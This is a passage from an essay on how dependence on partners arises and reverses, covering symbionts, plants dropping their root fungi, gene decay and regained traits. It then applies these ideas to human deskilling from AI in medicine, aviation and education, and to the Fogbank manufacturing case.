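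Nguyen and van Baalen found that many combinations of parameter values led to facultative partnerships. Symbionts became obligate only if life inside the host was productive enough, though a greater loss of fitness from finding hosts could also favor this outcome. If finding hosts did not reduce fitness, a symbiont that could reproduce both inside and outside the host would always outcompete the others.

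This result is compatible with the amoebae and wasps, because the model describes when giving up independence would benefit the symbiont and leaves out evolution in the host. In the amoebae and wasps, the host became dependent, apparently without any advantage from doing so. The model also leaves out the random build-up of harmful mutations that damaged *Buchnera*. It therefore gives a reason to expect that useful partnerships will often remain optional, but it does not rule out other routes to dependence.

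### From the laboratory to the pond

Laboratory experiments can show how quickly dependence arises, and sometimes how, but not how often it arises in nature. Jeon's amoebae were fed regularly and did not have to compete with healthy ones. In the first years they were small and grew slowly, and in a pond they might have died out before they could adapt. Sørensen and colleagues write that few such experiments exist, and that the early ones did not compare different environments, so they cannot show which conditions encourage dependence.

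Attempts to create partnerships suggest that most infections would not become something the host needs. In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, researchers injected bacteria into a fungus. The fungus walled off *E. coli*, which ended the partnership. Another bacterium passed to the fungus's offspring, but only rarely until the researchers repeatedly selected offspring that carried it. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* notes that such artificial partnerships tend to be unstable and grow very slowly at first.

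Many lasting partnerships appear to have started as harmful infections. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study that reconstructed the ancestry of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts and inferred that 32 had begun as parasites. But that study included only successful partnerships, so it cannot show how many infections ended because the host died or lost the bacteria. *Wolbachia* is a useful check because it infects a wide range of insects, and *Asobara tabida* is unusual among them in depending on it.

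Another long experiment shows that an organism can become tied to a partner because its competitors have changed. Researchers sealed a green alga, a bacterium and a single-celled predator together for more than five years. Some of the algae came to live inside the predator, while others stayed outside. Algae sometimes escaped from the predator, but by then the free-living algae had adapted better to life outside and outcompeted them.

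## Plants that dropped their fungi, and abilities that came back

Plant roots provide some of the clearest evidence on how dependence ends. Most land plants trade with arbuscular mycorrhizal (AM) fungi, which grow into their roots and spread fine threads through the soil. Werner and West explain in *Plant relationships breakdown when they meet new ‘fungi’* that the fungi supply minerals such as phosphorus and nitrogen and receive sugars from the plant. Yet 10 to 20 per cent of plant species now live without AM fungi, although their ancestors had them.

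### About 25 departures

In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) investigated what plants that lost their fungi had in common. They gathered records of root partners for 3,736 species of seed plants and used a family tree to infer where lineages had gained or lost AM fungi. The common ancestor almost certainly had them, and most of its descendants have kept them for more than 350 million years. Lineages lost them completely about 25 times.

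This number is uncertain, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 across 100 alternative versions of the family tree. It is also a minimum, because it leaves out plants that dropped only some of their AM fungi and plants that dropped them all and then died out.

Most of the lineages that left have another way to get minerals.

| Alternative | How it works | Does the plant still need another species for this? |
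|---|---|---|
| Other root fungi | Distantly related fungi do a similar job | Yes, a new partner |
| Nitrogen-fixing bacteria | Bacteria in the roots turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form | Yes, a new partner |
| Parasitism | The plant takes minerals from other plants or from fungi | Yes, a host |
| Carnivory | The plant traps and digests small animals | Yes, prey |
| Cluster roots | Dense tufts of fine roots extract scarce minerals | No |

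In the first two cases, the plant replaces one partner with another. Werner and colleagues describe the other three as abandoning the mutualism, but a parasitic plant still depends on another species, which it exploits. Cluster roots are the clearest case of reversion, because the plant gets its nutrients without a partner.

Werner and colleagues then compared four kinds of plants: those with AM fungi only, those with an alternative only, those with both and those with neither. Lineages tended to stay in the first two groups for a long time. Pines, for example, switched to other fungi more than 200 million years ago. All the plants with neither lost their fungi within the last 30 million years. In the researchers' model, these plants regained AM fungi at about ten times the rate at which plants with only AM fungi lost them.

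No older lineages have neither. Those that once did may have died out or taken their fungi back, and some may have partners that nobody has noticed. Researchers recently found that alpine rock-cress, which belongs to the cabbage family and has no AM fungi, gets phosphate from a different kind of fungus.

Records of AM fungi are often wrong because other fungi in a root can look similar and AM fungi are easy to miss. Werner and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if a quarter of the reported presences and a quarter of the reported absences were wrong, and reached much the same conclusions.

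Plants with two root partners also tended not to keep both for long. Werner and colleagues suggest that the partners may provide benefits too similar to justify the resources needed to maintain both. Sap-feeding insects, by contrast, often end up needing both their old bacterium and a new one.

The plants that dropped their fungi may never have needed them as much as aphids need *Buchnera*, which limits what we can infer from them about deep dependence. Each plant picks up AM fungi from the soil, and Fisher and colleagues found that hosts tend to depend less on partners they acquire this way.

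### Leaving can be permanent too

Plants that stop partnering with fungi may lose the ability to partner with them again. In *Comparative Phylogenomics Uncovers the Impact of Symbiotic Associations on Host Genome Evolution*, Delaux, Varala and colleagues (2014) examined the genes that plants use to recognise AM fungi, admit them to the root and exchange nutrients with them. Some of these genes also have other functions, while others have no known use outside the partnership.

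The researchers first tried to grow AM fungi on 32 species from the order that includes cabbages. Only one, the drumstick tree *Moringa oleifera*, hosted them well. The family tree suggested that the others had all inherited a single loss of this ability. Hosts and non-hosts both had the partnership genes that also do other jobs, but the researchers found the genes used solely for the partnership only in hosts. They found the same pattern in at least four other lineages that had lost the partnership independently, including spinach and sugar beet, a carnivorous bladderwort and several parasitic plants.

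Lupins are a useful test because they have no AM fungi but still house nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and the two partnerships use some of the same genes. Lupins have kept the shared genes and apparently lost those used only for the fungal partnership. When Delaux and colleagues searched the DNA of 15 species from the lupins' wider family for one of these fungal genes, they found it in every species except the three lupins.

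Relaxed selection explains this pattern well. Once a plant lineage has no fungi, selection no longer maintains the genes for partnering with them. Those genes decay, and eventually the plants cannot form the partnership even if it would help them. Independence can therefore become as hard to reverse as dependence. The frequent returns to partnership in Werner and colleagues' model presumably involved plants in which these genes still worked.

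It is less clear what starts the process. A plant might first evolve another way to get minerals and then no longer need its fungi. Delaux and colleagues argue for the opposite order, in which the plant loses a partnering gene first. Early-branching lupins have neither AM fungi nor cluster roots, so cluster roots probably evolved after lupins lost the fungi. Some plants with an alternative, such as carnivorous sundews, can still host the fungi.

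Plants might lose a partnering gene before the partnership ends because harmful microbes may exploit the same genes to enter a root. Barrel medic, a small relative of clover, resists one such microbe when a mutation disables a partnering gene. Delaux and colleagues suggest that disease could favour the loss of one gene, after which the partnership fails and the remaining genes decay in a "domino effect". Werner and colleagues' reconstruction allows for either the gene or the partnership to be lost first, and the order may have differed between lineages.

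### Which partnerships end

Werner and colleagues, citing Sachs and Simms's 2006 review *Pathways to mutualism breakdown*, describe several ways a mutualism can end. An organism may evolve its own way of doing what its partner did. Some flowering plants, for example, stopped relying on animals and returned to wind pollination, producing large amounts of fine pollen. Others switched partners, from birds to insects. A mutualism can also end because one partner starts to exploit the other, and the exploited partner may then do better alone. Some parasitic moths, for example, descend from pollinators.

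Outside events can end a partnership before either side evolves. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (2026) gives the example of invading ants that have disrupted the mutualism between African acacia trees and the ants that live on them.

Biologists disagree about how often bacteria stop being mutualists. Werner and colleagues cite family-tree studies in which this was rare, and the bacteria that did stop were more likely to return to living freely than to become parasites. But *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* reports that bacteria that hosts acquire from their surroundings often lose the ability to form partnerships. These bacteria spend part of their lives outside a host, and adapting to life there may make them worse partners.

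In *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence*, Chomicki, Kiers and Renner (2020) identify four main pathways by which organisms come to depend on a mutualism. They also found support for the prediction that weakly dependent species return to independence more often than strongly dependent ones. This could be partly because the effects of facultative partnerships vary more with circumstances than those of obligate ones, and a partnership whose value varies will sometimes be worth leaving. Chomicki and colleagues caution that species follow diverse paths both into and out of dependence, and they call for closer study of unequal dependence.

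Chomicki and Renner (2017), in *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability*, found 12 cases in which plants that house ants in hollow chambers had lost their partnership with ants. All 12 apparently involved generalists, which are not tied to particular ants. The losses occurred high in the mountains, where suitable ants are scarce. The size of the chambers' entrance holes had barely changed in specialised plants, but evolved rapidly after a partnership ended.

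A plant that accepts various ants probably depends less on any one kind, though it can still depend heavily on ants. If the pattern carries over to AI, organisations should find it easiest to stop using systems that are replaceable and often unavailable. An organisation that has rebuilt its work around one reliable system would be more like a specialised plant.

### How long an unused gene can be repaired

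Leaving a partner does not restore the abilities an organism lost while it had one. In the nineteenth century the palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued that an organism never returns exactly to an earlier state. Later biologists turned this into "Dollo's law", which holds that a lost structure cannot reappear.

In 1994 Marshall, Raff and Raff estimated how long the genes behind a lost ability remain usable when they are silent, meaning still present in an organism's DNA but no longer used by its cells. Selection does not remove mutations from silent genes, so eventually a mutation will ruin them. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* (Jackman, Lynch and Gibert, 2025) reports the upper limit of the 1994 estimate as 6 million years.

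Some mutations replace one letter of DNA with another, which may do no harm. Others add or remove letters. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, so these mutations usually garble the rest of the gene. Meredith and colleagues (2009), in *Molecular Decay of the Tooth Gene Enamelin*, found garbled versions of a gene for tooth enamel in all the armadillos they examined.

A simplified example shows how quickly the damage can build up. Suppose that a silent gene of 1,000 letters undergoes two replacements every million years, half of them harmful, and one harmful addition or removal every five million years. It then suffers 1.2 harmful mutations per million years on average, and the chance that it has none after t million years is

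P = e^(−1.2 × t)

A control sequence is a short stretch of DNA that helps determine when and where a gene is active. If it has 50 letters and mutates at the same rate per letter, it acquires only 0.06 harmful mutations per million years.

| Time without use | Chance that the gene is undamaged | Chance that the control sequence is undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 30% | 94% |
| 3 million years | 3% | 84% |
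| 6 million years | 0.07% | 70% |
| 20 million years | Almost zero | 30% |

The rates in this example are invented, but published simulations show a similar contrast. In *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) report that the chance of reactivating a long gene falls sharply after about a million years, while sequences shorter than 100 letters may remain restorable for tens of millions. Collin and Miglietta put the limit for restoring a whole gene at about 8 million years, and certainly no more than 16 to 24 million, based on how quickly spare copies of genes disappear.

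### Exceptions to the limit

These limits apply only to genes that have a single job. Many genes have several, and if one job disappears, selection preserves the gene for the others. For example, the ancestors of zebrafish lost the teeth in their mouths at least 50 million years ago but kept teeth in their throats. When Jackman and colleagues stopped zebrafish embryos from breaking down retinoic acid, a signalling molecule, the embryos began to form teeth in their mouths.

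Guenther's marsupial frog naturally evolved working teeth in its lower jaw more than 200 million years after the ancestors of modern frogs apparently lost theirs. Frogs kept their upper teeth throughout, so they never stopped needing the genes for making teeth.

Birds have no teeth. Some mutant chicken embryos begin to grow them, but without enamel, because the genes for enamel have decayed. *Molecular Tooth Decay*, a commentary on Meredith and colleagues' study of placental mammals, notes that no lineage regained enamel after one of its essential genes had decayed. *Can colour vision re-evolve?* explains that owl monkeys are very unlikely to repair a broken gene for one of the pigments used in colour vision, because the pigment has no other job in the body.

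An organism may also get a lost gene back from a species that kept it. Forni and colleagues describe yeasts that lost the genes for using galactose, a sugar, and regained them from other yeasts tens of millions of years later. *Trepomonas*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors were parasites, seems to have returned to living without a host with the help of genes from bacteria. *Monocercomonoides* also used genes from bacteria to replace an essential function of its mitochondria.

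Humans have only partly lost the ability to make vitamin C. A mutation in our primate ancestors disabled the enzyme for the final step, but the genes for the earlier steps still work because the body uses them for other purposes. People who delegate a skill to AI may also keep parts of it. A translator who delegates all translation to AI but still reads and writes in both languages is practising much of what the job requires. They should find it easier to resume translating than someone who has stopped using one of the languages.

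### Fat that wasps could still make

Parasitic wasps once seemed to far exceed the repair limit. Their larvae feed on another insect and take over its fat. In the early 1990s, researchers found that adults of several species did not build up fat even when they had plenty of sugar, which most animals can turn into fat. *The Drosophila‐parasitizing wasp Leptopilina heterotoma* describes a later comparison of more than 90 insect species, which found this inability only in insects with a similar way of life. The family tree suggested that the wasps' common ancestor had lost the ability more than 200 million years ago and that at least three lineages had regained it.

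*Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* (Visser, Alborn and colleagues, 2021) gives another explanation, based on *Leptopilina heterotoma*, a wasp that develops inside fruit fly larvae. The researchers let each mother lay eggs in two species of fly, one with about 63 micrograms of fat and the other with about 91. They fed her adult daughters honey mixed with water that contained a heavy form of hydrogen. Any new fat a wasp made would contain some of this hydrogen.

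Across 17 families, wasps that developed in the lean flies generally made fat, while those that developed in the fatter flies generally did not. The wasps within each family were sisters, so inherited differences could not explain the result. The two fly species might have differed in more than fat, so the researchers also raised the fatter species on a diet with a hundredth of the usual sugar, which made it lean. Wasps from three of four populations then gained fat after feeding, but those from Japan did not.

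Previous studies tested wasps on one host species at a time, which could easily mislead. *Variation in lipid synthesis, but genetic homogeneity, among Leptopilina parasitic wasp populations* compares wasps collected at Eupen in Belgium in 2013 and 2016. The 2013 wasps emerged with about 17 per cent fat and had 21 per cent after feeding on sugar. The 2016 wasps emerged with 27 per cent and had 13 per cent after feeding. Someone who tested only the 2016 wasps might have concluded that the population could not make fat.

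Other parasitic insects may have the same hidden ability, but this is uncertain. Visser and colleagues examined two key genes for making fatty acids, the raw material of fat, in two other wasps, a fly and a beetle, all thought to have lost the ability to make fat. Both genes looked intact. But cells also use fatty acids to build their membranes, so an insect could keep these genes even if it never makes fat to store. *Transforming hosts into nurseries and nutrients* (2025) still describes many parasitic wasps as unable to make storage fat as adults.

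To study how the ability could survive if wasps seldom needed it, Visser and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 individuals with a genetic switch that turned fat production on or off. At the start, the switch always selected the better option. If the simulated hosts were always fat from then on, mutations damaged the switch until it did no better than chance.

When hosts with varying amounts of fat returned about once every 100 generations, however, the switch's accuracy fell quickly at first but recovered to more than 90 per cent after about 100,000 generations. Selection had favoured versions of the switch that mutations were less likely to disrupt. When varied hosts returned only once every 1,000 generations, accuracy recovered to more than 75 per cent.

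Rare use therefore preserved the ability in the long run but not at first. For an organisation that occasionally practises working without AI, the early decline matters more than the later recovery, since it cannot wait thousands of generations. The experiments with living wasps apply more directly. People who never do a task unaided may still be able to do it, but testing this would require taking the AI away.

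### Lineages missing from the record

Most of this evidence comes from lineages with living descendants, so the count of 25 leaves out any plant lineage that dropped its fungi, found no alternative and died out. Suppose 100 lineages dropped their fungi long ago, and only 20 had an alternative. If the other 80 died out or took their fungi back, the only old losses biologists could see today would be in lineages that had an alternative. They might conclude that plants drop their fungi only when they have an alternative, even though 80 of the 100 did so without one.

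Having another source of what the fungi supplied might therefore prompt plants to drop them, or it might only keep alive plants that have already dropped them. Werner and colleagues' results do not show which, but they suggest that giving up a partner is risky without a replacement for what it supplied.

Surviving partnerships can also make dependence look safer than it was, because species that could neither replace a failing partner nor live without it would have died out. In Chomicki and colleagues' comparison, strongly dependent species may have returned to independence less often partly because they went extinct before they could. Extinction might also help explain why no farming ants are known to have returned to hunting.

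An ability can appear to have been regained when it was never lost. Jackman and colleagues warn that a trait may affect how often lineages split into new species or die out. Suppose species without a certain ability split more often. They would come to outnumber the species that kept it, and a method that ignored the difference in splitting rates could wrongly infer that the common ancestor of both groups lacked the ability. The species that had always had it would then appear to have regained it.

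## People who work with AI: which skills fade and whether they return

Several research groups have tested how well students, programmers and doctors work without AI after using it. Most tested people soon after removing the AI, and very few waited long enough to see whether a lost skill came back.

People can end up without a skill in three ways. A skilled person may lose it through lack of practice, a learner may never acquire it because the AI does the work people normally learn from, or a whole profession may stop training anyone in it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the first "deskilling" and the second "never-skilling". Both can affect the same person, since an experienced doctor may still be a beginner with an unfamiliar condition.

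### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

The best-known evidence that experts' skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video during the examination and mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that adopted an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system was on some days and off others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4 per cent). This is a fall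 of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a comparison of this kind cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over time, and much else changed in Poland. The country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have worked faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their earlier rates had been partly luck.

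Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. They may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In the second case, the doctors lost less skill than the main figures suggest, or none.

Several doctors, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), responded to the study in the same journal. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, nevertheless uses the fall to estimate how quickly people forget.

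### A trial that took the AI away

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study could not show what happens after doctors stop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing this. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

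| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was detectably better or worse after using AI than before. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often than at the start, and three found them more often.

These results are evidence against a large, lasting loss, but they do not show recovery. Nobody tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so their skill may have declined and recovered, or never declined. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland could disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps. If they paid it little attention, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

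The figures are also compatible with a smaller lasting loss. The inexperienced doctors gained practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre over three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on their study, reports that detection without AI did not decline and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Okumura's team included developers of the AI system.

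Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. None of the three colonoscopy studies measured a loss of skill and then followed the same doctors to see how quickly they regained it.

### Pilots who lost track of the flight

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer, and research on them suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

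Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers now do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Only two said they practised with all of it off at least sometimes. The pilots still flew by hand reasonably well. While approaching the airport area, for example, they strayed from 15 per cent of their assigned speeds without automation and 8 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

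The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. They had to use radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none had practised recently. They strayed from 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. They also had difficulty recognising faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Casner told Inside Science that pilots in this situation have to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

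Pilots whose minds wandered less while the automation was flying tended to do better on these mental tasks. Following what a system does may therefore preserve some of the skill, even if the person never takes over. This is only a correlation among 16 volunteers, and Casner and colleagues had no earlier tests of the same pilots to show how much skill each had lost.

Much of what people now delegate to AI, such as writing and analysis, resembles navigation more than holding an aircraft level. If the pattern in pilots carries over, these skills will need more frequent practice.

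### Relearning is faster than learning

How much it matters that an expert is rusty depends on how long the skill takes to recover. Psychologists describe this with a measure called savings, the share of the original learning time that a person does not need the second time:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a measure called savings, the percentage of the original learning time that a person saves when relearning something. Someone who took 400 hours to learn a skill and 100 hours to regain it would have savings of 75 per cent. Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and relearned them later, saving about a third of the time after a day and about a fifth after a month. A doctor's or pilot's skills rest on years of practice and probably last much better, but his results can't be used to estimate how much better.

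Airline trainers are optimistic about handling skills. Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, a report on workshops for the industry, states that a very experienced pilot who has not flown for weeks or months can recover handling skills in less than one full simulator session. This is professional opinion, and it concerns the skills that pilots retain best.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test. EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021), from the European Union's aviation regulator, notes that the pandemic kept more people out of practice, and for longer, than ordinary sick leave does. Fortune (2021) interviewed pilots and read anonymous safety reports, and found that ability and confidence varied among returning pilots, including some who had completed retraining. One reason was that a simulator cannot reproduce the pressure of a real cockpit.

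None of the AI experiments described here measured how long relearning takes. If savings are large, a rusty expert can stop depending on AI after a fairly short refresher course. If the AI failed without warning, there would still be lock-in by time until the expert finished the course. People who never learned the skill have no savings and need the full 400 hours.

### Learners who skip the learning

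*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of how AI affects learning, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students came from about fifty classes and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

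*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that practice scores rose by 48 per cent with the ordinary version of the AI and by 127 per cent with the version with hints. When the students lost access, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The version with hints largely removed this harm. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. The trial covered one school and about 15 per cent of a year's mathematics, so it cannot show what years of such practice would do.

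Experienced programmers had a similar problem when they learned something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe an experiment they ran in a research programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half could use an AI assistant, and all then took a quiz without it. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group was not reliably faster either, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant.

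Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
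| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested or more able. The quiz also came straight after the tasks. In two pilot studies, about 25 to 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so unaided skill can be hard to measure.

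A drop in unaided performance does not always mean that people have lost or failed to gain a skill. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 adults worked on 11 fraction problems, either with the AI model GPT-5 available or alone. The AI group then lost access without warning, and everyone had three more problems. The AI group solved 71 per cent of these and the others 77 per cent. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent.

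The AI group had missed some practice and may also have become less willing to make an effort, but is unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. In an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent for the others. How the researchers excluded weaker participants may have exaggerated that gap, and in the larger experiment the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Lost motivation might return within the hour, but the experiments ended too soon to tell.

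Other experiments had mixed results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised trial, earlier use of AI did no detectable harm once the AI was removed, and less educated participants who had used it did slightly better on the follow-up questions than similar people who had never had it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped people play a board game but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The difference could be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask.

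*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of the few experiments that retested learners later. At the second test, 41 per cent of the students who had used AI could not recall any line of the code they had produced, compared with 4 per cent of those who had worked alone. The experiment had only 55 students, and someone who forgets a particular line may still be able to write a new one.

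*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors, but found that those who had learned colonoscopy with AI scored better on quality measures once they worked independently.

### When a profession stops training

In all of these experiments, other people still had the skill. A student who had learned too little could ask a teacher, and a doctor whose skill had faded could practise with a colleague. This is no longer possible if a profession stops teaching a skill and the last people who have it retire.

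This third case most resembles gene loss. A species loses a gene only when no working copy remains. If the gene breaks in one individual, others can still pass on working copies. A rusty expert is more like the laboratory amoebae that stopped using one of their genes while infected with bacteria and switched it back on once the bacteria were gone.

Something like relaxed selection also happens to human skills. Once an AI system does the work that required a skill, employers stop hiring for the skill, examiners stop testing it, and teachers spend the time on something else, so it can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it.

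Suppose a country has 1,000 doctors who can read a certain kind of scan unaided. Each works for 40 years, so 25 retire every year and 25 new ones replace them. If medical schools stop teaching the skill, 750 of these doctors will still be working after 10 years, 500 after 20 and none after 40. The loss would be easy to miss, because for the first decade or two most departments would still have somebody who had once learned the skill. The country might run short of capable teachers much sooner than it would from retirements alone, because the remaining doctors' skills would also be fading.

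Unlike a species, a profession that loses a skill still has textbooks and recordings, and an AI system that can do the task might also be able to teach it. But the first new learners would have no earlier training to build on and perhaps no experienced teacher, so rebuilding the skill would probably take far longer than retraining people who once had it.

Nobody appears to have measured this third case for AI yet, but aviation shows how a profession can prevent it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that US regulators have repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying skills, even though automation does most of the flying.

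Tests without AI can have a similar effect. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people who practised on a programming website between 2018 and 2025. Some may have used AI to help them practise and others to avoid practising, but both groups could produce equally good work with it. Yao compared the website's records with the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying process favours people who use AI to support their practice. Such tests put people who lack the skill at a disadvantage, much as natural selection does to organisms that lose a gene they still need. The study is observational, so other differences between the programmers may explain part of the pattern.

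### Skills that nobody misses

Many tools have made skills obsolete without doing much harm. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and hardly anyone thinks they should learn. AI may likewise free people to become better at something else.

Van de Sande and colleagues interpret the Polish results as "skill reallocation", which they compare to what happened with calculators and autopilots. They argue that when AI reliably marks possible growths, doctors can spend less effort watching every frame of the video and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this reallocation becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish figures show no clear sign of a benefit, since detection with AI was no better than unaided detection had been before, but a detection rate does not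 measure how well doctors judge the growths they find.

Programmers also describe gains. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster, 37 per cent work that had been beyond their reach, and 12 per cent new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents. Many said they had learned new skills. These are the developers' own accounts, and they may be mistaken, as Bastani's students were about how much they had learned. The new work may be real, but if developers can do it only with AI, it makes them more dependent.

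People are more likely to miss a skill if they need it to check the tool that replaced it. Calculators are so rarely wrong that their users seldom need to check them by hand. But as long as people are responsible for code that AI writes, finding errors in code is one of the skills they most need to keep, and the gap between the groups in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was largest on questions about this skill.

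Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off, and measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. How often people need such practice will depend on the skill. Casner and colleagues explain that US aviation rules let pilots flying alone in good visibility go almost two years without practice, but allow those who fly by instruments only six months.

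## Organisations that had to do without a technology they relied on

An organisation can lose an ability even if none of its staff gets out of practice. It may close a plant, fail to keep records or fall out with a supplier. When it has to do without something it relied on, it can relearn how to do the work itself, or find another supplier and remain dependent.

### Remaking a lost material

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some US nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains these weapons, needed more Fogbank to extend the W76's life, but production had ended around 1990. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and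 only a small pilot plant remained.

NNSA planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

GAO puts the resulting cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million fixing production and $23 million developing an alternative material. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who could not yet start the work.

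The trouble arose partly because the original makers had not known that the warheads needed one of Fogbank's impurities to work as intended. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on an account that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2009, reports that staff reconstructed the process from historical records and made Fogbank that was purer than the old version. NNSA then had to change the process to put the impurity back. More complete records might not have helped, since nobody had thought the impurity worth recording.

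NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blamed the difficulty of building a new production line after closing the old one, though it accepted that retirements had made this harder. The impurity helps reconcile the two accounts, because NNSA still had a recipe but following it no longer produced the same material.

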